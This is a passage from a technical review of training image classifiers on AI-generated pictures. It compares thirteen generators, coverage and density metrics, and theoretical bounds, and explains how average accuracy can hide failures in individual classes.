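Paxton and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by replacing only the generated frogs with real photographs. Recall for frogs rose by 92 points with ResNet-50 and 91 with MobileNetV2, so it had been at most 8% and 9% before. But precision for frogs fell by 52 and 42 points, and recall fell in all nine other classes. The mean F1 score fell by 3 to 7 points across the three networks. Frogs were now the only class trained on real photographs, so the networks probably learned to label anything that looked like a real photograph as a frog, and all the test images were real photographs.

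Mixing real photographs into all ten classes worked much better. With 10% real images, the F1 score for frogs rose sharply, and with 30% to 40%, the networks did about as well as with real images alone. Further training on a real set a tenth of the full size also helped the networks already trained on CIFAKE1, raising the F1 score for frogs from 0.12 to 0.74 with MobileNetV2 and from 0.49 to 0.93 with the ViT.

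## Why better-looking generators can make worse training sets

Most of the generated training sets in the previous section came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a comparison of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025, the oldest produced the best training set, although newer generators follow prompts more closely and make pictures that look more like photographs.

### Thirteen generators compared

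*When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares image generators by training a ResNet-50 on each one's pictures of 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each generator made 500 pictures per class, with the class name as the prompt and a guidance scale of 2. The study tested each ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same classes, then on new pictures from the same generator. A ResNet-50 trained on 500 real photographs per class got 73.0% of the validation photographs right.

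The table gives accuracy in per cent. A distilled generator imitates a slower one in far fewer steps, here four instead of 50.

| Generator | Year | Real photographs | New pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
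| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

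The decline is uneven. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.0 scored nine points higher than those trained on images from 2.1 or XL, and Lumina 2.0 also did better than Flux-dev. Excluding distilled generators, average accuracy on photographs is 45.5% for 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025, but the 2022 figure is based on only one generator and the 2025 figure on two. Accuracy for the distilled generators was very low in 2023 and improved slightly afterward.

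Accuracy on photographs tends to be lower when accuracy on the generator's own pictures is higher (rank correlation about −0.8). Choosing the generator with the highest accuracy on its own pictures would have meant using SDXL-Turbo, which made the second-worst training set.

The researchers don't report accuracy by class, but the averages limit what it could be. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures averaged 9.9% across 200 classes of equal size, so it can have reached 50% in at most 39 of them. It missed more than half of the photographs in each of the remaining classes, of which there were at least 161. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 allows much more variation, with high accuracy in some classes and low accuracy in others.

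The researchers also trained object detection and segmentation networks on pictures from five of the generators, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 again came first and Qwen-Image last. They reused the pictures from the main experiment, so this is not independent evidence about the generators.

### Density and coverage

To see where the generated pictures lie relative to photographs, the researchers used two measures that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020. CLIP first turns every image into a list of features. Around each real photograph $r_i$, imagine a ball $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. *Density* counts how often generated pictures fall inside these balls, and *coverage* is the share of balls that contain at least one generated picture:

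$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[s_j\in B_i],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } s_j\in B_i],$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the generated pictures. If the generated pictures were just another equally large sample of photographs and $k$ were 5, density would be about 1 and coverage about 97%.

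Suppose instead that there are 100 photographs and 100 generated pictures, and that every generated picture falls inside the balls of the same 20 photographs. Density is then (100 × 20)/(5 × 100) = 4, and coverage is 20%. High density with low coverage means the pictures cluster around a few typical photographs. If both are low, most of the pictures are not near any photograph.

Across the 13 generators, accuracy on photographs was higher where coverage was higher and density lower. Many of the worst training sets had high density. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana had low density and low coverage. Stable Diffusion XL also tends to produce art-like pictures unless the prompt asks for something else. The newest generators often put the object in the centre of the image, against a blurred or plain background.

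Classifiers trained on generated pictures did badly on photographs, even though a classifier trained on photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well. Most of the generated pictures must therefore show the right kind of object, but with too little variety. Some of the errors may still come from pictures of the wrong object. The 200 classes include "nail", which Stable Diffusion drew as screws and bolts, and "crane", which is listed among the machines but is also a bird.

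### Texture and fine detail

Flawed surface texture is another possible cause. To separate shape from texture, the researchers converted all images to depth maps, which show only how far away each point is, and trained and tested a ResNet-50 on these. They also trained BagNet, a network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The gap between training on generated pictures and training on photographs shrank on depth maps and grew on patches, as expected if texture is the problem. The gap was also larger when the images kept only high frequencies, which carry edges and grain, than when they kept only low frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness.

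These tests show that the textures are flawed, but not how much the flaws reduce accuracy. Another experiment partly answers that question. Stable Diffusion and Flux generate a compressed version of an image, which an autoencoder turns into pixels. The researchers compressed and restored the real training photographs with the autoencoders alone, trained classifiers on the results, and tested them on unaltered photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

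| Training photographs | All frequencies | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The autoencoders badly damage fine detail, but a classifier that sees the whole image loses only two to three points of accuracy. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of photographs lowers accuracy by 27.5 points, so its autoencoder seems to explain less than a tenth of the loss. Autoencoder damage also cannot explain why Flux-dev made a much worse training set than Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Flux's autoencoder does no more damage. This experiment does not measure whether other parts of a generator also harm texture.

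### Detailed captions

The researchers also had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and used the class name followed by the description as a prompt. Accuracy and coverage rose, most of all for generators that had done badly with class names alone. The captions improved results on depth maps but hardly on texture patches, so they mainly repair what the pictures show and how it is arranged. (The paper is inconsistent about density: its results section reports a fall and its discussion a rise.)

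The number of different captions also matters. The researchers compared 500 captions per class with 100 captions used five times each. Repeating captions reduced accuracy most with generators that depend on detailed prompts, such as Qwen-Image. A generator that follows its prompt closely probably makes similar pictures from the same caption, so the variety has to come from the captions.

Captions written from real photographs are a best case, which the researchers call impractical. Anyone who has 500 photographs per class to caption can train on them directly and reach 73% accuracy.

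### The choice of guidance scale

Using a guidance scale of 2 for every generator may have made the comparison unfair. Fan and colleagues found that the useful range depends on the generator. It was 1.5 to 10 for Stable Diffusion and lower for the other two they tested, Imagen and Muse. With captions, 2 was the best setting they tried for Stable Diffusion. The oldest generator may therefore have run near its best setting, and some newer ones far from theirs.

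Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, followed up the comparison with newer generators. They wanted distilled generators to make better training data without becoming slow. Their main example, FLUX.2-klein, normally makes a picture in four steps. They trained a small correction to its first step, so that it jumps directly to the state that the slower original generator would reach from the same noise and prompt with no extra guidance (a scale of 1). The training loss is the average of

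$$\bigl\|\,x_1+(\sigma_a-1)\,v(x_1,1,c)-x^{\star}_{\sigma_a}(x_1,c)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $x_1$ is the starting noise, $c$ is the prompt, and $v$ is the prediction of the corrected network. The noise level falls from 1 to 0 as a picture forms, and $\sigma_a$ is the level at which the jump ends, about 0.72 for FLUX.2-klein. The target $x^{\star}_{\sigma_a}$ is the state of the original generator at that level. The correction then switches off, and the distilled generator finishes the picture in one more step.

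The table shows the percentage of real photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly after training on the generated pictures. The prompts put class names into simple templates for describing a photo. The 200-class training sets had 500 pictures per class, and the 1,000-class sets had 1,281. SD-Turbo is a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Generator | Classes | Distilled | Distilled and corrected | Original, unguided |
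|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 200 | 19.1 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| SD-Turbo | 200 | 19.8 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 1,000 | 8.4 | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| SD-Turbo | 1,000 | 12.7 | 32.1 | 44.1 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached 45.7% here but only 30.5% in the comparison of 13 generators, which also used 200 classes and 500 pictures per class. That 15-point difference is as large as the gap between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.5 in the earlier comparison. The two experiments used different guidance, prompts and training recipes, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from guidance.

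A more controlled test on 100 classes varied only the guidance used for the target that the corrected first step was trained to reach. With the newer generator, FLUX.2-klein, accuracy fell from 43.2% with an unguided target to 31.5% at a scale of 2 and 20.1% at the default of 4. With the older SD-Turbo, it fell only from 43.7% to 41.2% at a scale of 2. If the generators of 2024 and 2025 respond like FLUX.2-klein, using one setting for every generator exaggerated the decline, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with the best setting for each.

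Better settings don't fully remove the decline. On 200 classes, the unguided original of FLUX.2-klein beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 by about two points, but on all 1,000 classes it was seven points behind. The evidence supports only the conclusion that, with short prompts and ordinary settings, most newer generators make worse training sets than Stable Diffusion 1.5 does.

The correction changes how a picture begins but not the last step, which adds the fine detail. On 100 classes, it raised accuracy with FLUX.2-klein images from 17.1% to 43.8%. Most of the accuracy loss it repairs must therefore come from the early steps, which settle the layout, rather than from texture added at the end. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the correlation with coverage, because the 13 generators differ in many other ways.

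### Descriptions written without photographs

Bartkowiak and colleagues also tried prompts that a language model wrote without seeing any images. On 100 classes, the correction to FLUX.2-klein added 26.9 points with simple templates, 6.4 with captions of real photographs, and 2.1 with the language model's descriptions, probably because the richer prompts had already supplied most of the missing variety. On 1,000 classes with 100 pictures each, the uncorrected FLUX.2-klein with these descriptions came within 2.7 points of the corrected version with templates. At least for this generator, the descriptions can therefore provide part of the benefit of captions without requiring real photographs. With SD-Turbo, the correction still added 16.7 points, so rich descriptions were not enough for that generator.

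The 26.9 points are an average, but its margin of error reveals something about the classes. Bartkowiak and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 23.5 to 30.4 by resampling the 100 classes. An interval that wide implies that the gain had a standard deviation between classes of about

$$\frac{(30.4-23.5)/2}{1.96}\times\sqrt{100}\approx 18\text{ points}.$$

Some of this variation is chance, because each class has only 50 test photographs. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points, which leaves roughly 15 points of real variation. Some classes probably gained more than 50 points, and a few gained nothing.

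Training on generated pictures can also lower accuracy on photographs even when the prompts are varied. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) made 60,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and a late-2025 version of Qwen-Image. Their prompts combined subtypes, scenes, camera angles, lighting and actions, with more than 100,000 possible combinations per class. They used the pictures to further train 17 networks that already classified CIFAR-10 photographs well. Average accuracy on the photographs fell from 94.9% to 75.7%. ResNet-50 fell from 93.7% to 52.0%, although it classified 98.7% of new generated pictures correctly. The loss depends heavily on the network. A vision transformer lost no accuracy, while two closely related networks, ConvNeXt-Base and ConvNeXtV2-Base, fell from about 98% to 92.6% and 73.6%. Because all 17 networks had already learned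 from photographs, the experiment measures how much they forgot, not how well they could learn from generated pictures alone.

### Covered and missed photographs

A network can get almost every generated picture right and still fail on photographs. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, explain this mathematically for two classes. They assume that an image has the same label probabilities whether it is real or generated. They then split the real photographs into a part that the generator covers and a part that it misses, meaning that it has zero probability of producing any image there. The error of a classifier $h$ on photographs splits in the same way:

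$$\text{err}_{\text{real}}(h)=\text{err}_{\text{covered}}(h)+\text{err}_{\text{missed}}(h),$$

where each term on the right counts the errors in that part as a share of all photographs.

The synthetic error limits the first term. If no kind of covered image is more than $C$ times as common among photographs as among generated pictures, then

$$\text{err}_{\text{covered}}(h)\le C\,\text{err}_{\text{synthetic}}(h).$$

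With a synthetic error of 0.5% and $C=10$, misclassified covered photographs make up at most 5% of all photographs. Odunlami and colleagues prove that when the generator covers all photographs, a classifier trained on more generated pictures improves on photographs at a similar rate as on generated pictures.

The synthetic error does not limit the second term. Reversing the best possible classifier's answer on every missed photograph leaves its synthetic error unchanged, because the generator never produces those images, but makes it do as badly as possible on them. A sufficiently flexible network can come arbitrarily close to this reversed classifier, and no amount of synthetic test data would reveal its errors. A small average distance between the two sets of images does not limit the second term either, because a missed photograph can lie extremely close to a generated picture.

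Odunlami and colleagues built a network that classifies generated pictures correctly but misclassifies photographs. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a model caption them, and used the captions as prompts for four recent generators. They then trained the network on the generated pictures with correct labels and on the photographs with reversed labels. In the most extreme result, its error was 99.25% on photographs and at most 0.5% on generated pictures. To do this, the network must distinguish generated pictures from photographs, and a separate test found that a network can do so almost perfectly with these images.

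The example is deliberately artificial. Nobody trains on photographs with reversed labels, and Odunlami and colleagues expect ordinary training to almost never produce such a network. They also trained networks with 90 architectures on generated pictures alone. For each generator, networks that made fewer errors on generated pictures tended to make fewer errors on photographs, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

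That result suggests that a synthetic test can rank the networks correctly, but not that it can measure how large their errors on photographs will be. For example, synthetic errors of 1%, 2% and 3% would correlate perfectly with real errors of 30%, 40% and 50%. The result also compares networks trained on pictures from the same generator. Across the generators in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a lower error on generated pictures went with a higher error on photographs. A synthetic test set may therefore help someone choose among networks trained on one generator's pictures, but it is a bad way to choose the generator.

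### A bound for networks that change slowly

Missed photographs are less of a problem if the network's answer cannot change abruptly. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for an image, positive for one class and negative for the other. The score satisfies a *Lipschitz condition* with constant $L_f$ if, for any two images,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L_f\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If the score is 6 at a generated picture and $L_f$ is 2, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 3, so the network gives the same answer to every image closer than that. The correct answer must not change nearby either. Odunlami and colleagues therefore place the same condition, with constant $L^*$, on $f^*(x)$, the logarithm of the true odds between the two classes. Around each correctly classified picture that the generator could produce, the network is then as good as the best possible classifier within the radius

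$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

The network's error on photographs exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of photographs that lie outside all of these balls. This holds even if the generator never reproduces a real photograph exactly.

In practice, the true odds are unknown, so nobody can calculate this bound for trucks or bears. Forcing $L_f$ to be small also limits what the network can learn. But the bound resembles coverage, since both depend on how many photographs have a generated picture nearby. For coverage, what counts as nearby depends on the spacing of the photographs, while for the bound it depends on how confident the network is and how quickly its score can change. High coverage is therefore encouraging, but it does not guarantee accuracy on real photographs.

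### Coverage within each class

Odunlami and colleagues apply their split to all photographs together. Applying it to each class separately goes beyond their theorems, but it shows how a class can fail unnoticed. If the generator misses a share $m_k$ of the photographs of class $k$, recall for that class is

$$R_k=(1-m_k)\,R_k^{\text{covered}}+m_k\,R_k^{\text{missed}}.$$

Suppose that trucks make up 1% of the photographs and that the generator misses all of them but covers every other class completely. It then covers 99% of the photographs, and a network that gets every truck wrong loses one percentage point of overall accuracy. If the generator instead misses 90% of the trucks and the network recognises 95% of the trucks it does cover, recall for trucks could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%, depending on how many of the missed trucks the network also recognises. That number depends on the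 network's inductive biases, such as a tendency to give similar answers to similar images.

A small experiment by Odunlami and colleagues illustrates the danger of losing a class. They trained networks on points from two classes on either side of a line, then moved the region that supplied the training points. When the region moved across the line, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error on the real points rose almost immediately to the level of guessing. A network that always gives the same answer has that error when the two classes are equally common, with a recall of 100% for one class and 0% for the other. When the region moved along the line instead, both classes stayed in the training data, and the median error stayed well below guessing even after the training region no longer overlapped the real one. The error therefore depends on which photographs a generator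 misses as well as on how many.

Coverage measured on all classes together can also mislead about a single class, because it ignores labels. If all the pictures generated for "papillon" show butterflies, a photograph of a papillon dog may still lie close to generated pictures of another toy spaniel. The photograph counts as covered, but training on those nearby pictures teaches the network to label it as the wrong breed. Comparing each class's photographs only with pictures generated for that class would avoid this. Bartkowiak and colleagues measured coverage this way for 100 classes, using 500 real and 500 generated images per class, and averaged the results.

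### Why variety seems not to matter within a class

Fan and colleagues found almost no link between the diversity of a class's generated pictures and its scaling ability. This is consistent with coverage mattering so much across training sets, because their diversity measure, unlike coverage, does not compare the generated pictures with photographs. For the class "papillon", a dog breed, a varied set of butterflies would score higher on diversity than a set of nearly identical dogs, but only the dogs would cover any of the photographs.

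Scaling ability also differs from accuracy. A class that starts with high accuracy and improves slowly has low scaling ability, even though the network recognises it. The comparison of 13 generators measured accuracy at one fixed training-set size.

Fan and colleagues' class comparison also used captions and low guidance, which made the images fairly varied. Too little variety could still ruin a class at a guidance scale of 10, or with a distilled generator prompted with only class names, but their analysis would not show this.

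The two findings are therefore compatible. They suggest, but do not establish, that variety helps a class only if it places generated pictures closer to photographs that would otherwise have none nearby. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that a measure similar to coverage, the share of photographs that lie close to a generated picture, tracked average accuracy across many generator settings, but they caution that this does not establish reliable predictions for individual classes. A direct test would calculate coverage for each of the 200 classes and compare it with that class's recall. It should exclude classes whose pictures show the wrong object, such as butterflies and screws, because those classes alone could produce a correlation.

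## When an average misleads and how to report results

Most studies of generated training images report one average accuracy over 100 or more classes. This average is much less noisy than the accuracy of any single class, but whether it summarizes the classes fairly depends on how much their accuracies differ, which the average does not show.

### A shift that affects most classes alike

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested image classifiers on tiny changes between video frames. They chose one frame from each video, then took up to 20 neighbouring frames, all within about 0.3 seconds, that human reviewers had judged to look the same. A network passed a video only if it classified every neighbouring frame correctly. Their best network, a ResNet-152 trained further on video, classified 85% of the chosen frames correctly but passed only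 70% of the videos.

They then checked whether a few hard classes caused the drop. On their first dataset, which has 30 classes, they report an overall drop of 14.4 points and a median class drop of 14.0. Lions and monkeys did especially badly, but most classes lost accuracy, so the average describes this shift well. On their second dataset, the overall drop was 8.9 points and the median was 6.7, so the two figures matched less closely.

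The drop was probably so even across classes because motion and blur affect all kinds of object and the network had learned every class from real video. By contrast, the way synthetic training images differ from photographs varies by class. For example, someone chose 120 computer models of trucks for VisDA-2017, and a text-to-image generator produces images from each class name separately.

An average can misrepresent individual classes even when the median is close to the mean. The AlexNet trained on the VisDA renderings has a mean accuracy of 28.1% on COCO and a median of 26.7% across its 12 classes, but the accuracies of individual classes range from 3% to 64%. The mean and median are close whenever the class accuracies are spread evenly around the middle, however wide the spread. The video result is more convincing because Shankar and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of every class.

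### Trends across many networks

Another argument for averages is that they are predictable. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on the standard test set and on four newer sets of photographs. For standard networks, accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 for a re-collected version of the test set, 0.95 for objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. They use the fitted trend $\beta$ to define *effective robustness*:

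$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is a network's accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new photographs. A network on the trend line has $\rho=0$. Some networks trained on far more photographs than usual reached one or two points. With 1,000 classes of equal size, an advantage of two points could mean two points on every class, or 20 classes that went from complete failure to complete success.

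*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives linear trends in accuracy from two conditions. The first is that networks make similar mistakes, so a weaker network is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet networks, this happened on less than 9% of the images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. The second condition is that the shift does not greatly change the share of images on which the networks disagree.

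Suppose three networks score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test, and each stronger network correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. On a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy, the middle network can lie at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two if the shift is as large as the one between ImageNet and its re-collected version. If the shift can be any size, the networks might score 50%, 90% and 90% on the new test, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line.

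Neither condition prevents accuracy on a single class from collapsing. The limit on the shift excludes images that all the networks get right or all get wrong, because a change in how common these are raises or lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. If every network recognised trucks before the shift and none did afterwards, the line would be just as straight, and in a test set with 1,000 equal classes, each network's average accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

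Two networks that make similar mistakes overall can also differ greatly on a single class. If a weaker network is right and a stronger one wrong on 5% of all images, those could include every image of a class that makes up 5% or less of the test set. The weaker network would then recognise every image in that class and the stronger one none. Real differences are smaller than this but can still be large. SHOT raised mean accuracy on COCO by 36 points while lowering accuracy on cars by 10.

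These trends also come from networks trained on photographs, in most cases the same photographs. Mania and Sra suggest that a network trained on different data may not follow the trend, and name CLIP as a likely example. In the comparison of 13 image generators, every network had a different training set, and networks that were more accurate on their own generator's pictures tended to be less accurate on photographs.

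### Why overall and mean accuracy disagree

The choice between overall and mean per-class accuracy can change which method looks better. Peng and colleagues compared self-ensembling with AODA on their "unknown" task, in which the target data held roughly equal numbers of known and unknown objects. Self-ensembling is the student-and-teacher method that won the VisDA-2017 competition, and AODA is an adversarial method that adapts the network and detects unknown objects at the same time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

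| Method | 12 named classes | Unknown objects | Mean of all 13 classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ensembling | 73 | 53 | 72 | 64 |
| AODA | 60 | 87 | 62 | 73 |

Self-ensembling beats AODA by ten points on mean per-class accuracy but trails it by nine points on overall accuracy. "Unknown" is one of 13 classes, so it counts for 7.7% of the mean, but it makes up 47% of the photographs. If the accuracy of each class stayed fixed, the two methods would tie on overall accuracy when about 28% of the objects were unknown. Self-ensembling would be the better choice below that share, and AODA above it.

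The averages also hide the results for single classes. The two methods recognise trucks equally badly, while self-ensembling leads by 21 points on knives.

If the photographs of each class stay the same, readers can calculate a fixed network's overall accuracy on a different mix of classes by reweighting its per-class recalls. The result always lies between the lowest and highest recall, which gives a simple test of whether an average is fair. If every class has a recall between 80% and 90%, no change in the mix can take accuracy outside that range.

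Reweighting is less reliable when the network adapts to the target photographs, because changing the class mix also changes what the network learns. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with ten unknown objects for every known one. Reweighting the recalls from the balanced test would give an overall accuracy of about 55% for self-ensembling and 85% for AODA. The actual figures were 53% and 68%. AODA fell short because its accuracy on unknown objects dropped from 87% to 69%.

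Peng and colleagues report only mean accuracy for the standard 12-class task, but overall accuracy follows from their class sizes. On COCO it works out at about 32% for the source-only AlexNet, whose mean is 28.1%, and about 82% for self-ensembling, whose mean is 85.5%. Overall accuracy is therefore higher than the mean before adaptation and lower afterwards. (The networks differ too, since self-ensembling used ResNet-152.)

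The sign depends on whether the large classes do better or worse than average:

$$\text{overall}-\text{mean}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{n_k}{N}-\frac{1}{K}\right)\bigl(R_k-\bar R\bigr),$$

where $n_k/N$ is the share of the photographs in class $k$, $R_k$ is its recall and $\bar R$ is the mean recall. Cars make up 18.8% of the COCO photographs, compared with 8.3% if all classes were equal. AlexNet's recall for cars is 24 points above its mean, which adds 2.5 points to its overall accuracy. Self-ensembling's recall for cars is higher, at 64%, but this is about 21 points below its own mean and costs it 2.2 points. Cars thus account for most of the difference in both cases.

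A large gap between accuracy averaged over all images and accuracy averaged over classes shows that accuracy varies with class size. Classes can still differ in accuracy when the gap is small, because their contributions to the gap can cancel out. If all classes are the same size, the gap is always zero.

### Training methods that help the average and harm some classes

Augmentation, such as random cropping and colour changes, usually raises accuracy, as it did in Tang and Jia's tests with renderings. Tang and Jia don't report results by class, but studies of networks trained on photographs suggest that augmentation may lower accuracy for some classes.

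Balestriero and colleagues found in 2022 that cropping and colour changes can favour some ImageNet classes over others, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy losses of up to 20% on individual ImageNet classes from stronger augmentation. If 50 of the 1,000 classes lost 20 points each, a gain of just over one point on each of the other 950 would keep the average level.

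Part of the accuracy loss from augmentation is due to ImageNet's labels. Many of the affected classes are hard to tell apart or often appear in the same photograph, but ImageNet counts only one answer as correct. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted any object in the picture as a correct answer, many of the losses shrank, because augmentation had partly changed which of two defensible answers the network gave. Other losses remained, and changing the augmentation for particular classes raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

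The augmentation strength that gives the best average accuracy may therefore be too high for some classes. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) found that stronger cropping raised average accuracy on three sets of small images up to a point, after which the average fell as some classes lost accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method to limit these losses. It measures success by the gap between the best and worst class accuracies, and by how much that gap grows when augmentation is used. The paper reports that the method reduced this growth on five datasets. But the gap depends on only two classes, so chance affects it strongly.

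Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image, can also harm one class more than another. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analyse two classes with normally distributed features. The robust classifier is generally less accurate on both classes when they are equally common, and the accuracy gap between them also grows when one is rarer.

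In one example, the common class is 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one, and an ordinary classifier gets more than 99.9% of each right. The robust classifier still gets more than 99.9% of the common class right but only 50% of the rare class. Its overall accuracy is 94%, so robustness might seem to reduce accuracy only modestly. The proof behind this example covers linear classifiers with unlimited data, so it shows how such a loss can arise but not how large it is in image networks.

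### Averages over severity

An average over test conditions can mislead as much as an average over classes. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make test pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog or a painting style. They trained a small add-on to the generator for each class and change. Increasing its strength makes the snow deeper or the style more pronounced, while the picture's layout stays similar.

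They tested more than 40 classifiers, whose ranking sometimes depended on the strength of the image change. With the painting style, a vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strength but more at high strength. An average over all strengths would not show this reversal. The pattern of failures also depended on the type of change. Failures increased gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style most of them occurred at around the same strength. This may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, to which classifiers could assign cartoon pictures of anything.

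Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength. Their classifiers were trained on photographs and tested on generated images, the reverse of the synthetic-to-real problem, but the advice applies to any condition that varies among the target photographs, such as crop size in VisDA.

The video results depend heavily on how they are summarised. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They attribute the difference from their own results mainly to their stricter rule, which counts a video as correct only if the network classifies every neighbouring frame correctly. A network that misclassifies one neighbouring frame in 20 in every video scores 95% on those frames but 0% under the stricter rule. Frame accuracy suits tasks such as sorting a photo archive, while the stricter rule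 suits systems that have to be right at every moment.

### How precise a class accuracy is

Results by class are more informative than averages but also less precise. If a class has $n$ independent test images and true accuracy $R$, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

For a class with 70% accuracy and 50 test images, the number per class in ImageNet's validation set, the standard error is 6.5 points and the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way. At the same accuracy, the interval extends 6 points either way with 200 images and 2 points with 2,000, roughly the size of VisDA's smallest COCO class.

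The formula assumes the images are independent. A classifier tends to get frames from the same video right or wrong together, so 200 frames from 20 videos may estimate accuracy little more precisely than 20 photographs would. Shankar and colleagues avoided this by choosing one main frame per video.

The formula also fails near 0% and 100%, where its interval shrinks to zero width. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Shankar and colleagues use for their overall accuracies, includes every accuracy that would not make the observed count too unlikely. If a network gets none of 50 trucks right, the interval runs from 0% to 7%, so 50 images are enough to identify a complete failure. In Shankar and colleagues' second dataset, "zebra" has only four main frames, which are too few for almost any conclusion. Even if a network gets all four right, its true accuracy on zebras could be as low as 40%.

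Small classes also make mean per-class accuracy noisy. One more misclassified zebra lowers recall for zebras by 25 points. With 22 classes, the mean then falls by about 1.1 points, while overall accuracy on the 2,030 frames falls by only 0.05 points. Overall accuracy is therefore worth reporting too, even when every class matters equally.

Comparing two networks on the same photographs is more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because the networks tend to get the same images right. Suppose both have a true accuracy of 70% on a class of 50 images. If their mistakes were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 9 points. If only the first network were right on 5% of the images and only the second on another 5%, the standard error would be 4.5 points.

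Per-class accuracy is noisy enough to mislead someone looking for the worst result among 1,000 classes. If a change in training had no real effect on any class, the largest apparent loss would still be around 15 points. Part of a reported maximum loss of 20 points could therefore be chance, though averaging over repeated training runs reduces this noise.

### Finding the worst classes without being misled by chance

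The lowest of 1,000 per-class scores is partly due to chance. Classes do differ in true accuracy, so the lowest-scoring class is usually a weak one, but its true accuracy is probably a little higher than its score.

A low percentile depends less on any one class than the minimum does. With 1,000 classes, 50 have accuracies below the fifth percentile. Noise still lowers it a little by widening the spread of scores. If true accuracies follow a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true fifth percentile is 45%, and the measured one would be about 43% with 50 images per class. But a percentile does not show which classes fail, and it is little use with VisDA's 12 classes, where the fifth percentile is roughly the minimum.

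A pooled estimate corrects each class by moving its score towards the mean:

$$\tilde R_k=\bar R+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(R_k-\bar R).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of a class score and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. The variance of the measured scores is roughly $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so subtracting the average $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. In the bell-curve example the fraction is 0.84, and a class that scored 20% has an estimated true accuracy of 28%.

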